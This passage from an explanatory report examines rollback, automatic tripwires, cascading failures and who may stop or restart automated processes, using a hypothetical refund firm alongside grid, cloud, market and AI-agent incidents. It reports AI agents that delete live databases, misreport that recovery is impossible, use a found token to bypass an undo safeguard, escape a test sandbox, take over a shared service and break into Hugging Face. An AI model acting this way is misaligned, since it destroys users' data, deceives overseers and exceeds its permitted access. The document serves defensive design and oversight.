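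Building the key from the content of the request can instead make a necessary change look like a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that such a key would have blocked every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. But it would also have matched necessary changes in 30 cases, for example when an agent had to put the same product back in a basket it had emptied. The refund firm can avoid both problems by using the claim number, which its own software assigns before any agent sees the claim.

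### Compensating in reverse order

When a job has several steps, each one needs its own compensating action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed this arrangement, called a saga, for databases in 1987. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
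| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark |
| 2 | Tell the warehouse to expect a parcel | Cancel the notice |
| 3 | Send the payment | Recall the payment |
| 4 | Send the confirmation e-mail | None |

If the payment fails at the refund firm, the software cancels the warehouse notice and then removes the mark. It sends the e-mail last because an e-mail can't be recalled. Compensating actions can fail too, so each needs its own key so that the software can safely repeat it, and the software must alert a person to any that keep failing.

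Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested 500 agent jobs that included an irreversible e-mail but should have ended without sending it. A saga let out 400 of the e-mails because it acted only after the fact, and restoring a checkpoint and trying again let out 200. The researchers' own system held each e-mail until the whole job had succeeded. It let out none, and it still delivered all 500 e-mails in a matching set of valid jobs. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the e-mail, their system let out 300, so its protection depends on classifying actions correctly. The researchers used their own versions of sagas and checkpoints, so commercial products may do better or worse.

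Holding cannot protect a job with two irreversible steps, because whichever step goes first, the other may then fail.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's whole task. The agent changes a shadow copy of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Software checks the whole task before releasing anything. This can catch steps that are harmful only in combination, such as reading a log that contains a password, summarising it and posting the summary. The system stopped all 45 risky tasks in the researchers' test, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Undoing the local changes took about four thousandths of a second, though the researchers tested this on only five sequences of actions.

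Few agent systems have any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included rollback of outside effects such as payments.

### Reversing a release automatically

When the cause of a fault is a new version of the software, the firm can have the old version put back without waiting for a person. The usual method compares two small groups:

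1. The software sends a random share of the work to the new version and an equal share to the old one.
2. It compares the groups on measures that the firm chose in advance.
3. If the trial group does worse by more than chance would explain, the software sends all work back to the old version. Otherwise it gives the new version a larger share.

The comparison group controls for changing conditions. A holiday rush affects both groups equally, but in a comparison with last week, its effects would look like effects of the new version.

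Suppose the refund agents approve 60 per cent of claims, and new instructions wrongly raise this to 75 per cent. With about 150 claims in each group, the usual statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many claims takes two and a half hours at one claim a minute per group, and in that time the new version approves about 23 extra refunds, worth $920. The firm should decide beforehand when to run the test, because repeating it after every claim would produce many more false alarms.

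A large cloud service often has many releases under way at once, and any of them may have caused a given fault. Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to find the release responsible (Li, Cheng et al., 2020). It matches signs of failure to releases by time and place, ranks the likely causes, and decides whether the harm is serious enough to stop a release.

*Gandalf* reports that, after more than 18 months of use in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the system had a precision of 92.4 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent for releases to the software that carries customers' work. About one in 13 of its stops was therefore unnecessary, and no bad release got past it to cause a major outage in the service that rents out computing. For the software that manages the cloud, precision was 94.9 per cent and recall 99.8 per cent. These results are based on crashes and errors that machines report automatically,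 so a firm should not expect the same accuracy from a system that watches agents' decisions.

Microsoft later described Gandalf as a global watchdog that works alongside tests before release, gradual rollout and local watchdogs. Cloudflare's Snapstone does a similar job for configuration changes.

Researchers have since applied the idea to agents that repair cloud services. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, which records each action an agent takes and scores the severity of the problem. If the actions make the problem worse by that score, a separate undo agent reverses them. Evidence for such methods is still limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviewed the field and found that most of the evidence came from test environments and code repositories, with only one study of agent applications in real use.

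### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. An agent's claim that recovery is impossible is no more reliable than its claim to have finished a task.

Vanlightly also describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in that folder. An agent that has lost track of its actions is a poor choice to undo them, so the undo procedure should run outside the agent, from a log the agent cannot edit.

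In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, the agent bypassed an undo feature. It found an access token (a password for software) on the user's machine that gave it access to the company's whole account with Railway, its cloud provider. Railway held deletions made through its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. But the agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

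According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's founder said the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The same command therefore made both inaccessible to the company, and staff began rebuilding records by hand. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it eventually recovered all the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

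Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the deletion of backups. Reviewers at other firms should test every route to a destructive action, since one unprotected route is enough to let it through. Firms should also keep at least one backup in a separate account that no agent's credentials can open. A firm that could not survive 30 hours without its data needs a faster way to restore it, and should time the restoration in a drill.

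### How rollback goes wrong

Rolling back can do harm even when the firm has a safe backup. The old version may misread data written by the new one. Suppose a new release of the refund software records amounts in cents instead of dollars. If the firm then returns to the old release, that release will read a $40 refund, stored as 4000, as $4,000. The firm can avoid this by splitting the change into two releases. The first reads both formats but still writes dollars, and the second starts writing cents. The firm can then safely reverse the second release. The old version can also be faulty itself, as at Knight Capital.

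Restoring one system also leaves it inconsistent with others that have acted on the bad output. *ACRFence* cites a case in which restoring an earlier copy of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords, brought back single-use access tokens. A firm that revokes its agents' access and then restores the previous day's copy of its password store could give the agents their access back.

Sometimes a firm has no clean copy to restore. If the refund agents began approving excluded claims three weeks ago and the firm keeps backups for two weeks, every backup contains the fault. A firm should keep some checkpoints for longer than its slowest check takes to find a fault. It should keep the log even longer, because staff can use it to find and correct each wrong entry when no clean copy exists.

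An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a change in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, and then had a colleague save another. The standard undo command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's. A command that means "undo the last change" is dangerous wherever several people or agents work at once. An undo command should instead name the change to undo, and stop if anything has happened since.

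### Recalling the refunds

If the refund firm's tripwire acts after one minute, 200 refunds worth $8,000 have gone out. The undo procedure could run as follows:

1. Hold all payments and e-mails.
2. List every refund sent since the rate rose, using the payment gateway's record.
3. Recall all 200 without sorting them first. The bank needs five minutes.
4. Add a reversing entry to the accounts for each recall that the bank confirms.
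5. E-mail a correction to the customers.
6. Check the claims, and pay the 20 or so genuine ones again.

The last step will fail if it reuses those 20 claim numbers, because the payment system has stored them as paid and will return the old result without sending any money. The software has to record each recall and then create a new key for the second payment, such as the claim number with a 2 after it. Agents should not be able to create such keys, or they could pay any claim twice.

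Now suppose there is no tripwire, and staff discover the fault after an hour. They stop the agents and order a recall at once, but the agents have already sent 12,000 refunds worth $480,000. The recall takes effect at minute 65, by which time the refunds from the first 35 minutes are final.

| | Refunds | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled by the bank | 5,000 | $200,000 |
| Already final | 7,000 | $280,000 |

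The only compensating action left for the 7,000 final refunds is to ask customers for the money back. If one claim in ten is genuine, the firm has paid out $252,000 in error, and it needs to know which customers to ask. Checking every claim at five minutes each would take 583 hours and cost about $17,500 in wages. The check is worth doing if customers return more than about 7 per cent of the $252,000.

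Restoring the customer accounts from a copy made before the fault would make matters worse. The restored accounts would not show the 7,000 payments, so those customers could claim again, and the check that refunds never exceed what a customer paid would not block the new claims. The firm could lose up to another $280,000. When a wrong payment cannot be recovered, the accounts have to keep the record of it and add a correction.

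### When there is no earlier state to return to

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rollback will work for AI agents, just as they doubt kill switches. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and they argue that such a state may not exist once an agent has taken consequential, irreversible actions.

Some agents take actions that cannot be undone. An hour after its fault began, the refund firm cannot return to its earlier position. But it can reach a new safe state in which the agents are off, the accounts match the bank's records and staff have a list of everyone who owes money. The firm has still lost a large sum, but the loss has stopped growing and nobody needs to act within minutes. Designers should describe such a state in advance for each irreversible action, including who has to be told and what the firm will offer them.

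Some harms cannot be undone. If a calendar agent tells a colleague about a medical appointment, the colleague will still know about it after any apology. Asking for approval first would prevent the disclosure, but frequent requests interrupt the agent's work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs in which nobody was attempting an attack, under a rule that required approval for any action other than an exactly reversible change. The rule would have interrupted the agents 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that oversight in general can take away the independence that makes agents worth using.

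The objection is therefore strongest for agents whose work is mostly irreversible, such as one that writes to members of the public all day. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of automating the work, and restoring a checkpoint can't unsend one. But the firm can limit how many messages the agent sends before a person reads a sample. If the limit is 50, a fault can reach at most 50 people before someone has a chance to notice it. The limit should be no higher than the number of people with whom the firm could put things right. If it could not do so with even one person, the agent should not send messages without approval.

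## When the tripwire spreads the failure

When a tripwire takes part of a system out of service, the remaining parts have to do that part's work. If they have little spare capacity, more tripwires act, and each one adds to the load on the parts still running. The safeguards can then do more damage than the original fault, as Perrow feared.

Suppose ten servers share a firm's traffic, each at 85 per cent of capacity. A health check, which automatically removes slow or unresponsive servers, finds two running at half speed and removes both.

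| Servers in service | Load on each |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 85% |
| 9 | 94% |
| 8 | 106% |
| 7 | 121% |
| 6 | 142% |

After the check removes the two slow servers, the remaining eight are overloaded and respond slowly, so the check removes them too, until none are left. The original ten had enough capacity for the traffic. Together they could handle as much as nine good servers, and sharing out the traffic according to speed would have loaded each to 94 per cent.

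In general, N servers at a load of u can lose k of their number without overload only if

u × N / (N − k) ≤ 1

A group of ten that has to survive the loss of two therefore can't normally run above 80 per cent.

The refund firm could make the same mistake with its five country groups. Suppose each group's tripwire trips at 20 refunds a minute and holds the group until someone checks it. The firm passes a held group's claims to the others so that customers don't have to wait. A holiday rush then brings 40 refunds a minute, all genuine.

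| Groups still working | Average refunds per minute in each | Average time until the next group trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 13 hours |
| 4 | 10 | 72 minutes |
| 3 | 13 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 40 | 1 minute |

The first trip is bad luck, but the other four follow in less than an hour and a half. If the firm had left the held group's claims in a queue, the other groups would have stayed at eight refunds a minute, and only one country's customers would have waited.

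### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

Health checks had a similar effect at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. The account below follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and all times are Pacific.

The failure began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. For resilience, three copies of a program applied new address lists independently. One copy fell behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, a newer one was in place, and it overwrote that one. A second copy, which was deleting old lists, then deleted the list that had just been applied, which removed every address. New connections failed from 11:48 p.m. until engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m.

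The health checks went wrong later that morning. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many servers, and a separate system tests those servers and removes any that fail. A backlog left by the database fault delayed the network settings of new servers, but AWS's software put them into service anyway. Some checks then failed even though the equipment was healthy, and passed the next time, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back.

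This extra work slowed the checking system. Its late results set off another safeguard, automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a whole data-centre zone. Failover took working capacity out of service, and customers whose remaining servers couldn't carry the traffic got connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., all the healthy capacity came back, and the connection errors stopped. Engineers turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the service that launches servers had recovered.

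Other automatic repairs also backfired because they relied on replacement servers, which AWS was still struggling to launch. When health checks failed, automation shut down servers behind Lambda, which runs customers' programs. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired, and some customers' systems got stuck halfway through a replacement. AWS did not restore the last of them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

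AWS then planned a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

AWS could not launch new servers normally for hours after the database had recovered. A physical machine can take on new work only if it has a lease, a registration that expires unless a manager program renews it. Many leases had expired during the database fault. At 2:25 a.m. the manager began replacing them, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue.

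AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the managers, which emptied their queues. Every machine had a lease by 5:28. The database fault had lasted two hours and 37 minutes, and this part of the recovery took another three hours and three minutes.

Engineers call such an overload a metastable failure. A temporary shock overloads the system, and the overload sustains itself after the shock has passed, often through repeated requests.

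Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, oldest first, and normally receives 80. A customer's program that gets no answer within ten seconds sends its request again. If the service stops for nine seconds, 720 requests pile up, but it still reaches each of them in time and clears the backlog in 36 seconds. If it stops for 30 seconds, 2,400 programs are waiting when it restarts, each repeating its request every ten seconds. Requests now arrive at a rate of

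80 + 2,400 / 10 = 320 a second

The service is working at full capacity, but on old requests that the senders have already abandoned and sent again. No program gets an answer in time, and the number waiting keeps growing. Adding a little capacity would not help. If the service discarded every request older than ten seconds, its answers would go to programs that were still waiting, and the backlog would clear in about two minutes.

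A spurious trip can cause the same 30-second stoppage. Designers therefore have to check that the system can recover from a trip by itself, and that staff know how to restart it if it can't. AWS planned to add a test of lease recovery and to limit incoming work elsewhere in the system according to queue length.

### North America, 14 August 2003

Power grids had cascading trips long before cloud services did. When a protective relay detects a short circuit, it disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. This saves the equipment, and the electricity takes other routes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how this protection helped to black out an area with about 50 million people.

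These relays divide a line's voltage by its current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result is low. But a severely overloaded line can produce the same low result, so the relay can't distinguish the two.

That afternoon several lines in Ohio failed after touching trees that nobody had trimmed, and their load moved to other lines. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a major line called Sammis-Star, which was overloaded but had no short circuit. The relay was a backup meant to catch distant faults that other relays had missed. Over the next five minutes, backup relays and others with similar settings disconnected 13 more important lines. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants, many of which had disconnected to avoid damage.

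All those line relays worked according to their settings. The Task Force concluded that they did not cause the blackout but greatly widened it and sped it up. The backup relays wait only a second or two before disconnecting a line, whereas an overloaded line might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One line had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes. If the grid had stayed up for another 15 minutes to an hour, operators might have recognised the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio to save the rest. Investigators could not work out exactly how long each line would have lasted, so it is uncertain how much more time operators would have had.

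Disconnecting a power line moves its load onto other lines. Grid engineers can instead reduce the total load by disconnecting customers, which they call load shedding. This helped most of New England keep its power, and the investigators' model suggests that automatic load shedding in north-east Ohio might have reduced the overloads that spread the cascade.

The trips also helped to end the cascade. Once enough lines had opened to separate the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid, the areas to the south and west were mostly unaffected. Dense networks of high-voltage lines had absorbed the surges there. So disconnection can contain a failure if each remaining part can run alone, but otherwise spreads it.

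### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Load shedding did not help in the Iberian blackout because the grid's voltage was too high, not too low. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports the main facts in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), its briefing on the official investigation.

Many power plants hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without doing useful work. When a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage at other plants rose further.

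| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were open |

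The whole sequence took 24 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. A permitted voltage could therefore disconnect a plant. Some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and others disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips broke the requirements.

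Load shedding started as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found that load shedding may have added to the surge, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that such schemes sometimes make high voltage worse. Two electricity companies with plants in Spain paid for that review, so they had an interest in how it described the grid's weaknesses, but on this point it matches the government's finding. ENTSO-E concludes only that load shedding could not stop the collapse.

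Connecting shunt reactors automatically might have helped. These devices lower the voltage, but Spanish operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

The refund firm faces a similar choice when its queue grows. Starting more agents helps if there is a real rush of requests, but if the cause is a fault, the extra agents would issue wrong refunds faster. An automatic response needs a signal that distinguishes the two cases, such as a person's check of a few recent refunds.

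### Trading halts

In a market, a tripwire that fires spreads fear and uncertainty as well as work. Many traders place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. Each order is a small tripwire, and each sale pushes the price down towards the level that triggers the next order.

The five-second trading pause used in the Flash Crash of May 2010 interrupts this kind of chain. The exchange's software starts the pause when stop-loss orders would otherwise push the price below a permitted range. According to IFM (2011), a financial markets education body, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. It began at 2:45:28 p.m., when the main share-index futures contract (an agreement to trade at a future date) reached its low for the day.

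Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program behind the largest sale kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know what the price would have done without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee that advised US regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

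Halts worked much less well on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US share prices down sharply at the opening. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed trading in many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says this affected nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds, which own baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. Without prices for those shares, traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, and trading was halted 1,278 times. By one estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, about 85 per cent of that day's halts were in these funds.

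The delayed openings are only part of the explanation. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although the shares it holds are listed on a different exchange. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) also blames inconsistencies in when and how the exchanges responded.

China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known argument against halts. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the rule's first trading day, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, the index took about 12 minutes to fall 5 per cent. When trading resumed, it fell another 2 percentage points in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

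The rush fits a theory economists call the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which brings the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this in 1994. Evidence from real markets is less clear. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues studied shares in Taiwan, where prices could not move more than a set percentage in a day. Prices rose noticeably faster as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit was weak, so the study is better evidence of a rush to buy than of a rush to sell. The Chinese index might also have kept falling on 7 January without a halt rule.

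Traders have more reason to rush to sell when they can see the limit coming and will lose a lot if they are caught by the halt. In China everyone could watch the index's fall approach 7 per cent, and anyone who had not sold by then had to wait until the next day. In May 2010 a trader caught by the pause had to wait only five seconds. A short pause is therefore less likely to cause a rush than a long one, although it gives people less time to find out what is wrong.

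### Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

AI agents may come to trade services with one another much faster than people could supervise. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for such markets. The breakers would monitor signals such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

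The breaker would first act locally, by raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. At the extreme, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The researchers also want a stop to apply to tasks that an agent has delegated to others, and they want a safe way to resume if the stop proves unnecessary.

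This is a design for a future network, and nobody has shown that it would work. Experience with grids and share markets suggests some problems. If a breaker slows the fastest agents, their customers may move to other agents and overload them. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what counts as essential. An agent that checks payments for fraud may look non-essential even though some payments can't go through without it.

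The magnet effect could appear here too. Like Reid and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring details from the agents. But every agent will notice a rise in transaction costs, and some may rush to complete their transactions in case a full pause follows. Rate limits would at least restrict how much they could rush.

### When a shared AI provider stops

A shutdown can also reach many firms through a supplier they share, as when Anthropic disabled two models for everyone in June 2026. Proposed US laws that would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous models have drawn more attention to this risk. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are the most exposed, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. He advises firms to list the models they use and the work that relies on each,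 and Gary Barlet of Illumio recommends finding alternatives. Keeper and Illumio both sell security products, but the advice is sensible for a single firm.

Switching automatically to another provider works less well if every firm does it. Suppose three AI providers handle 50, 30 and 20 per cent of all requests, and each runs at 80 per cent of its capacity. If the largest stops, the other two have room for only a quarter of its work. If all its customers switch automatically, the other two receive 160 per cent of the requests they can handle, and their existing customers lose service as well.

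A firm therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on any AI model. The refund firm could keep recording claims through an ordinary web form and have staff handle the urgent ones. Ten people handling 12 claims an hour each could deal with a tenth of the normal flow. The firm could also pay to reserve capacity with a second provider, which would give it a better claim to service than switching automatically at the same moment as everyone else.

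Tripwires add to this risk when they rely on the same provider. If thousands of firms hold their payments whenever an AI monitor stops responding, an outage at the provider they share will make them all hold payments at once. Each firm's rule may be sound, but its managers should know that customers, suppliers and competitors may hold payments at the same time. A monitor that only counts payments does not need an AI model and would keep working during the outage.

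### Limits on the tripwire itself

A cap on how much capacity a tripwire may remove is the most direct protection against a cascade. It should depend on the load. If N servers are running at a load of u and the firm wants to keep each below 95 per cent, the most it can remove is

N × (1 − u / 0.95)

rounded down. For ten servers at 85 per cent, that is one server. On a quiet night at 40 per cent, it is five.

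When more servers than that fail their checks at once, the check itself may be wrong. Suppose each server breaks about once in 1,000 hours, and the checking system once in 10,000. The chance that three of ten servers break independently in the same hour is about one in eight million. Three simultaneous failures are therefore about 800 times as likely to come from a faulty check as from the servers themselves, unless the servers share a fault, such as a bad update sent to all of them at once.

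A firm can leave a suspect server in service if it is only slow. If the server gives wrong answers, the firm should remove it and reduce demand to match the remaining capacity. With two of the ten servers gone, the other eight can carry the traffic if the firm turns away about 6 per cent of requests. Turning away requests in this way, known as load shedding, does far less harm than losing all ten servers.

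The cap applies to trips that push work onto something else. A hold on refunds needs no cap as long as the held claims stay in their queue, because the hold then pushes no work elsewhere.

Some functions also need a minimum number of units to stay in service even when tripwires fire. Spain's grid operator had published a plan that required a minimum number of synchronous generators, which are large spinning machines that can help control voltage. EPRI could not tell whether the grid met that requirement on 28 April, but it found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. Server software can enforce a minimum by starting and testing a replacement before shutting down the old machine. AWS's repairs to Lambda and Redshift would have done less harm if they had followed that rule.

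Firms have to coordinate their trip settings with those of the systems around them. A trip level should be well outside the range in which the rest of the system may normally run, and in Spain it was not. The delay before a trip should be as long as the protected equipment can safely withstand, so that a brief spike has time to pass and a wider response has time to work. In 2003 nobody had coordinated the settings of lines, generators and load shedding to limit a cascade.

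The refund firm should ask its bank what limits it applies to payments. The firm normally issues 20 refunds a minute, so after a 15-minute hold, 300 are waiting. If the firm releases them all in one minute, the bank will receive 15 times the usual number of payments, and its fraud controls may block the whole account, including the payroll. If the firm releases 40 a minute instead, the backlog will clear in 15 minutes, even with new refunds arriving at the usual rate.

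Finally, a tripwire needs separate thresholds for stopping and resuming, like those that define the start and end of an alarm flood. The refund firm slows payments when requests reach 50 a minute. If it returned to normal as soon as the count fell below 50, a holiday rush averaging 40 requests a minute would switch the restriction on and off about every quarter of an hour. The firm could instead wait until requests had stayed below 30 a minute for ten minutes in a row. The restriction would then almost never lift during the rush, but would lift within about 11 minutes once demand was back to normal.

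Health checks can use the same method. Suppose a faulty server passes half its checks at random, and the system checks it every ten seconds. If the system removes or restores the server after a single result, the server goes in or out of service every 20 seconds on average. If the system removes it after three failures in a row and restores it after ten passes in a row, the server stays in service for a little over two minutes on average, then stays out for nearly six hours. But a faulty check could keep a healthy server out for just as long, so this rule is safe only with a cap on removals.

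## Who may stop, override and restart the process

An automatic trip still leaves some decisions to people. A clerk may see trouble before the count reaches any limit, a manager may want to override a trip to keep the process running, and somebody has to decide when to restart. If a firm hasn't decided in advance who may do these things, its staff will have to work it out during the emergency, as Knight Capital's did while the router kept trading.

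The refund firm could fit its answers on one page.

| Decision | Who may take it | What happens if nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold all payments | Anyone on the refund desk, without asking | The tripwire slows payments at 50 requests a minute and holds them all at 100 |
| Halt the agents | The duty manager or the engineer on call | The tripwire halts them at 200 requests a minute |
| Override a hold | The duty manager and someone from finance, together | The hold stays |
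| Restart | A manager who does not answer for the day's refund volume | The hold stays |

Stopping the process takes less authority than continuing it because a needless hold costs much less than a missed fault. Even a clerk who is right only once in 200 stops saves the firm money, by the cost rule for thresholds. The firm can also let its agents call a hold, but it should never let them lift one.

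### OpenAI, June and July 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking security tests in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents in a security test, which were also leaving one another messages on a shared service | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
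| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use made the shared service fail. Responders then found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service was running, without the weaknesses OpenAI had found | Resumed the security tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, then stopped the tests |

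On 27 June the responders found out where the activity came from, but that did not make it harmless. Odd network traffic is easy to accept as normal in a test of hacking skill. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission about a month earlier.

The shutdown on 5 July came only after the service had failed by itself. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted within two days. Within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Responders had noticed on 27 June that the agents were communicating, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand this. Whoever approves a restart should therefore read every recent alert about the same system, including those that staff have closed.

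OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Nobody can tell whether stopping the June test would have prevented the break-in, because later tests of the same model might have had the same result.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned only about a week after the event that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

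By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. A person with the authority to stop a model also needs a complete list of where it runs.

### When nobody answers

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also building software to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. OpenAI plans to specify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart.

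OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the 30 minutes allowed for a decision are separate. Even if everyone meets both targets, a pause may come an hour after detection.

A rule like this depends on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June the alert was accurate, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But staff could have called it false on the grounds that agents in a hacking test are certain to scan networks. A firm can remove this ambiguity by defining a false alarm as one where the recorded activity did not happen or the agent had permission for it.

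The time limit has to fit the process. Suppose the refund firm's tripwire asked a person before acting. It detects the sudden fault after one minute, and the bank needs five minutes for a recall, so the time allowed for an answer, W, must satisfy

1 + W + 5 < 30

or less than 24 minutes. With OpenAI's 30 minutes, the recall would take effect at minute 36 and the firm would lose $48,000. If the tripwire holds payments first and asks afterwards, a slow answer delays genuine refunds but loses no money.

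When Anthropic's detector flags an attempt to escape a test environment, software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Stopping first makes sense here because ending one test does little harm. Where a stop is expensive or dangerous, the firm may have to ask a person first, and it then needs enough people on call to answer in time.

### What to know before restarting

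Pressure to restart begins as soon as a process stops, so the firm should write its conditions beforehand. For the refund firm, they could be:

1. Staff know which part of the process contains the fault, and have repaired or disconnected it.
2. They have a list of the wrong refunds and have ordered any recall.
3. The repaired process gives the right answers on the claims recorded during the fault.
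4. The tripwire is working, with its original threshold.

People under pressure to restart most often skip the third condition, because a repair can look finished before anyone has tried it. OpenAI met this condition with a model it had built to work on its own for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures and strengthened the safeguards. It then restored staff access under continued monitoring.

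After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted its work in stages and did not automatically clear even the lower-risk security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to a more secure environment, and that safety research went first. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

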